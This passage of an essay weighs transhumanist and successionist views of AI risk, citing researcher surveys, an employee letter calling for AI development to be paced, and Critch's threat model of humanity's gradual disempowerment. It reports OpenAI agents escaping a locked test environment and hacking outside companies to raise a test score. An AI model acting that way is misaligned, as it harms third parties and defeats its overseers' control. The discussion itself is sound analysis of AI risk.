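Most of the available surveys don't measure support for a posthuman future. The largest, by AI Impacts, ask AI researchers for forecasts. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, nearly all of them answered the questions that mentioned extinction (97 per cent for one type of question and 95 per cent for the other). In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g.,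 human extinction)". Nearly half gave at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave zero.

The survey questions are worded as if extinction would be bad, so a successionist who was certain that AI would replace humanity, and was delighted about it, would have no clear way to say so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism's interest in existential threats, and reports a different objection, that such speculation distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This objection bears on whether the questions were worth asking, but it gives no reason to think the researchers answered them insincerely.

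In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, but the two need separating here because a control successionist would welcome some kinds of disempowerment. For example, humanity would be permanently disempowered if wise machines governed contented people forever, and a control successionist would be pleased with that outcome.

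Surveys of LessWrong readers give slightly more direct evidence about transhumanism. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* discusses a survey of 2,565 respondents that asked about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Interest in cryonics is a fair sign that someone wants a much longer life, though that person may still want to remain human.

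A later survey of LessWrong readers, in 2023, received 558 responses. Of those who gave a moral view, 64 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Consequentialists may find Shiller's argument easier to accept, but they can also think human extinction the worst possible result. Only 28 per cent considered themselves effective altruists, and another 35 per cent answered "sorta", so LessWrong readers cannot be treated as a sample of that movement. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) drew on about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. The results of such surveys may not represent the wider groups if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

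Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, estimated in 2024 that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seemed willing to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

Even if 15 people in a random sample of 300 said yes, the true share could easily be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Critch's colleagues were not a random sample, and he did not ask them a fixed question. It is also hard to know what they meant, since someone can say over dinner that humanity deserves to be replaced without being willing to help replace it. Critch lists several motives, including anger at humanity, love for an AI partner, and caring more about one's own projects than about who survives them. Some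 of the people he counted would probably never call themselves successionists.

*Make Yourself Human Again* (Palladium, 2023) describes a similar group, also based on conversations. Some of the accelerationists its author asked about the danger were naive optimists, and others were "honest extinctionists" who expected AGI to take over humanity's niche. Like the New York symposium, this confirms that such people exist, but it doesn't help to decide between 1 per cent and 10. Neither figure measures how many of the people who warn about AI want posthuman heirs.

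### Andreessen, Thiel and a letter from inside the companies

Andreessen's 2023 manifesto complained of a six-decade campaign against technology and listed "existential risk" among the campaign's names, along with sustainability and degrowth. He thus treated Bostrom's concept as a recent version of 1960s environmentalism. A year later, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. The New Zealand news site Scoop quotes Andreessen thanking him for choosing dynamism and growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

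The investor Peter Thiel went further in a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025 on the Antichrist. Newspapers reported that he said this century's Antichrist would be a luddite who wants to stop all science, and that he gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

Andreessen and Thiel accuse their opponents of hostility to technology. This is a broader charge than nostalgia, since a person can dislike machines without admiring any earlier period. The charge is plainly wrong about Yudkowsky. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* quotes him as saying that humanity had "literally nothing else" to bet on besides superintelligence if it was eventually to colonise the galaxies.

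The people who build AI have since supplied better evidence. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and over 1,200 the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories begin by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future. They warn that automated AI research may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research.

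A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this rattled even Altman, who had once told Verdon that nobody could outaccelerate him. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

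In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi collects statements from people who signed the letter. One, who works at OpenAI, assured accelerationist followers that they all still wanted to eliminate death and disease. It would be very hard to call this person nostalgic, since they oppose stopping AI, promise to fight any permanent pause, and hope that humans and many superintelligences will share the galaxy.

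The letter is limited evidence. It calls for the means to slow down later and takes no position on slowing down now. Zvi reproduces an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's had signed. Many of the others may not have heard of the letter in time, so the count doesn't show what most employees think. But more than a thousand people who chose to build AI for a living think the world may need to slow it down, which is enough to refute the claim that only people who dislike technology worry about AI.

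### Why motives settle so little

This rebuttal works only against a claim about motive. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the engineer Thomas Midgley Jr., who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. His exposure is good evidence that he believed what he said, but the lead was still poisonous, and someone who hated all technology could have been right about it. Similarly, Yudkowsky's love of technology is good evidence that he would rather be wrong about AI, but it doesn't show whether he is.

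Motives matter more to a listener who cannot judge the argument herself. Suppose an enthusiast warns about half of all dangerous technologies and one in twenty safe ones, while a pessimist warns about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 90 per cent of the safe ones. If the listener initially thinks a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the enthusiast's warning should raise this to about 53 per cent, and the pessimist's only to about 10.5 per cent. So the warning from the people who signed the letter is useful to a politician who has no time to study AI. Once she has time, she should look at the evidence they looked at.

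Enthusiasm for technology also brings a bias. Yudkowsky puts the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent, and *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* reports that Soares put his figure above 95. Both assume a machine so capable that no human resistance could stop it. The same assumption makes million-year lives and distant galaxies seem within reach. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity, with large effects that society gradually absorbs, expects neither paradise nor extinction. A transhumanist who warns about AI is credible because he is arguing against his own hopes, but he is therefore not an especially neutral judge of how powerful machines will become.

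That article compares the two outlooks to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, because the writer found it hard to take both outlooks seriously at once. The comparison makes the disagreement sound harder to settle than it is. People can examine separately whether engineers understand what their training methods produce, whether the resulting systems resist correction, and whether a much more intelligent machine could defeat everyone else.

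Almost every side now explains its opponents' behavior by their character. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, complains that the people who run the AI companies are "far too weird" to act reasonably. Some critics of the July letter suspect its signatories of seeking profit, while Andreessen sees a taste for decline in his opponents. Any of these descriptions might be accurate, but OpenAI's agents would have broken out of their testing environment regardless of how anyone felt about technology.

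### Whether a future can be idealised

People who idealise the past remember the village festivals and forget how many infants died. People can also idealise a future. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology will fix a broken world, extend the life of a mortal body, and free a mind trapped in matter. Each part makes the present look defective compared with conditions nobody has lived in.

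An idealised future is harder to correct than an idealised past, because historians can check claims about the past against evidence such as children's graves, and there is no such evidence about the distant future. It can also do more damage, because people can't return to the past but can spend a trillion dollars trying to create the future they imagine.

A transhumanist can avoid treating the best case as the expected one by asking how likely the good outcome is. If a year's delay has a 1 per cent chance of depriving someone of a thousand extra years of life, the expected loss is ten years. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is about five weeks.

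Bostrom and Yudkowsky can't easily be accused of this, because they describe possible disasters in much more detail than possible utopias. But they may idealise what comes after success. Yudkowsky often writes as if humanity only had to solve alignment to have a good future. Nielsen argues that no civilisation can solve alignment permanently. He points out that if machines replaced humanity, they would have to worry about a still more powerful successor going rogue.

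Nielsen also doubts that a superintelligence would be safe even if it did exactly what its users asked, because it would speed up discoveries of every kind, including weapons that small groups could make cheaply and that others could hardly defend against. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release six megatons, but it released fifteen because lithium-7, which they had thought inert, took part in the reaction. Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches that cannot start a harmful fire. Societies have mostly left matches alone and relied on better materials, inspections and alarms. By 2014, the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

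Yudkowsky might answer that a superintelligence with good values would notice such dangers early and prevent them. Perhaps it would, but it would have to watch everyone, including any rival machine. Nielsen warns that surveillance gives the watchers power over the watched, and he does not yet know of a reliable way to prevent abuse. Even a world that had solved alignment would still have politics and accidents, and it might be much less pleasant than the future Yudkowsky imagined for his beings of light.

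A revised form of the nostalgia charge therefore applies to transhumanists, which is that they judge the present by an idealised future. The charge is serious against accelerationists who foresee no danger except regulation, but milder against people who spend most of their time on what could go wrong.

### Human values without the human species

Anyone who would accept posthuman heirs needs a standard for telling good heirs from bad ones, and the charge of humanism makes that standard hard to choose. If the standard is human values, the position is still humanist, though it now favors what humans care about rather than the human species. If it is something else, anyone who adopts it has to explain why, by that standard, it would be a loss for machines to replace us.

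Yudkowsky and Soares choose human values, since they judge heirs by whether they care about one another and live full lives. This is a real change from preferring one's own species. Nonhuman heirs can qualify, but humans set the standard, and the child-eating aliens in Yudkowsky's story would have set a different one. He can reply that everybody has to judge by the values they have. It would be odd to demand more of him, but Ellul could have given the same reply in defence of freedom.

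It also matters which humans set the standard for what is valuable. In *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?*, Vallor says that the humanism of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment had a heavily gendered and racialised ideal, the rational, self-determining individual who rises above the networks of care that hold communities together. Of the LessWrong readers who answered the 2023 survey, 89 per cent were male at birth, 79 per cent were white and not Hispanic, and 67 per cent were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual. This does not discredit their values, because people outside the group also value love and joy. But a group like this might overlook something that most of humanity cares about, such as worship, or growing old among one's grandchildren. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, one omission could do great harm.

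In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor makes the related objection that the word "superhuman" implicitly erases what is most important about being human. A machine that beats people at every paid task has surpassed them at work, but whether it has surpassed them altogether depends on how much of a human life consists of such tasks.

There are several alternatives to human values as the standard, but under each of them humanity could disappear in some cases without loss. If only well-being counts, Shiller is right that happier artificial creatures would be an improvement, and replacing humans is a loss only when it goes wrong. If only the interests of people now alive count, killing them would be terrible, but there would be nothing to regret if later generations freely had fewer and fewer children until no one was left.

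In Vox, Samuel suggests another ground by asking to whom the machines would be more valuable than we are. Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." This is a good reply to Sutton, who asked Patel to take the universe's point of view, because the universe may not have one. It also doesn't require proof that humans are better, just as a Welsh speaker who wants her grandchildren to speak Welsh doesn't have to show that it is better than English.

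But conscious machines would presumably be valuable to themselves, so Samuel's principle gives them as good a reason to protect their future as it gives humans to protect theirs. The principle provides no way to judge which future would be better, and someone who relies on it has to stop claiming that a world of happy machines would be worse than ours. They can still object that it wouldn't be ours, and many people will find that sufficient.

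### Between the species and its successors

Several AI risk thinkers belong to neither side in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which asks readers which side they are on. Carlsmith hopes for a wiser civilisation that humans and AIs could share. Aguirre would let humanity decide about successors later. Critch hopes for progress on life extension within a few years and has no objection if some people want to become partly machine, but he objects to sacrificing everyone else for it, which he thinks is unnecessary and disloyal.

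Critch also explains why humans and AIs might fail to coexist even if every AI obeyed its owner. He distinguishes a machine economy of industries that machines need, such as mining, freight and construction, from a human economy of health care, farming, education and entertainment. If companies can run the machine economy without people, and enough owners don't mind, competition may move land, energy and money into it until pollution or shortages kill everyone. He gives this slow process a 50 per cent chance, on top of a 35 per cent chance that humanity loses control of an early AGI. These are personal guesses, and he does not expect others to agree.

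He therefore wants the world to permanently favour industries that serve humans, much as a powerful lobby gets governments to favour its members. This answers the dilemma about values by openly taking our own side. But if AIs became conscious, a permanent rule that put their interests second would be hard to defend to them, or to ourselves. A guarantee that humans will always have enough land, food and energy would protect people nearly as well, and would leave the rest of the universe open to whoever else came to live in it.

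### People who never agreed to a posthuman goal

All of these proposals affect people who have never heard of them. Vox says that the average person would probably find the Worthy Successor group's answers repugnant. The closest polling evidence comes from the organisers of an October 2025 public statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and there was strong public support. In their poll, 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The organisers had an interest in the result, and people who want a ban on superintelligence may still want their children to live to 150. Still, the poll suggests that AI companies have no popular mandate for what they are building.

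A defender of transhumanism can answer that nobody voted for the steam engine or antibiotics either, and that people dying of old age never consented to waiting. The comparison with antibiotics works for a treatment that each patient can refuse, but not for a change that would end the human species or put it under the government of machines, because that would affect even those who refused it.

Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a permanent ban, because even if only one person in a million refused, that would be eight thousand people. A majority vote is not enough if the minority would lose its children's future. The most defensible rule is probably a vote that also protects the way of life of those on the losing side. That rule would allow enhancement and settlements of digital minds in space, but it would exclude Shiller's empty earth as long as anyone wanted to stay. It would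 also exclude the trade that Yudkowsky said he would make.

To consent, people also have to know what they are agreeing to. Faggella praised the July letter as a middle way between international tyranny and uncontrolled AGI. Soares, in comments that Zvi quotes, attacked the letter's phrase "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to wipe everyone out. The phrase is also vague because it could mean cheaper medicines, an end to ageing or a galaxy of superintelligences, and a citizen who supports pacing has not agreed to any of these.

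Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, argues that the public can't decide democratically how fast AI should develop unless companies disclose how they train their systems and what risks they find. People would also need to know the goals, because a vote on speed alone wouldn't let them accept or reject posthuman successors.
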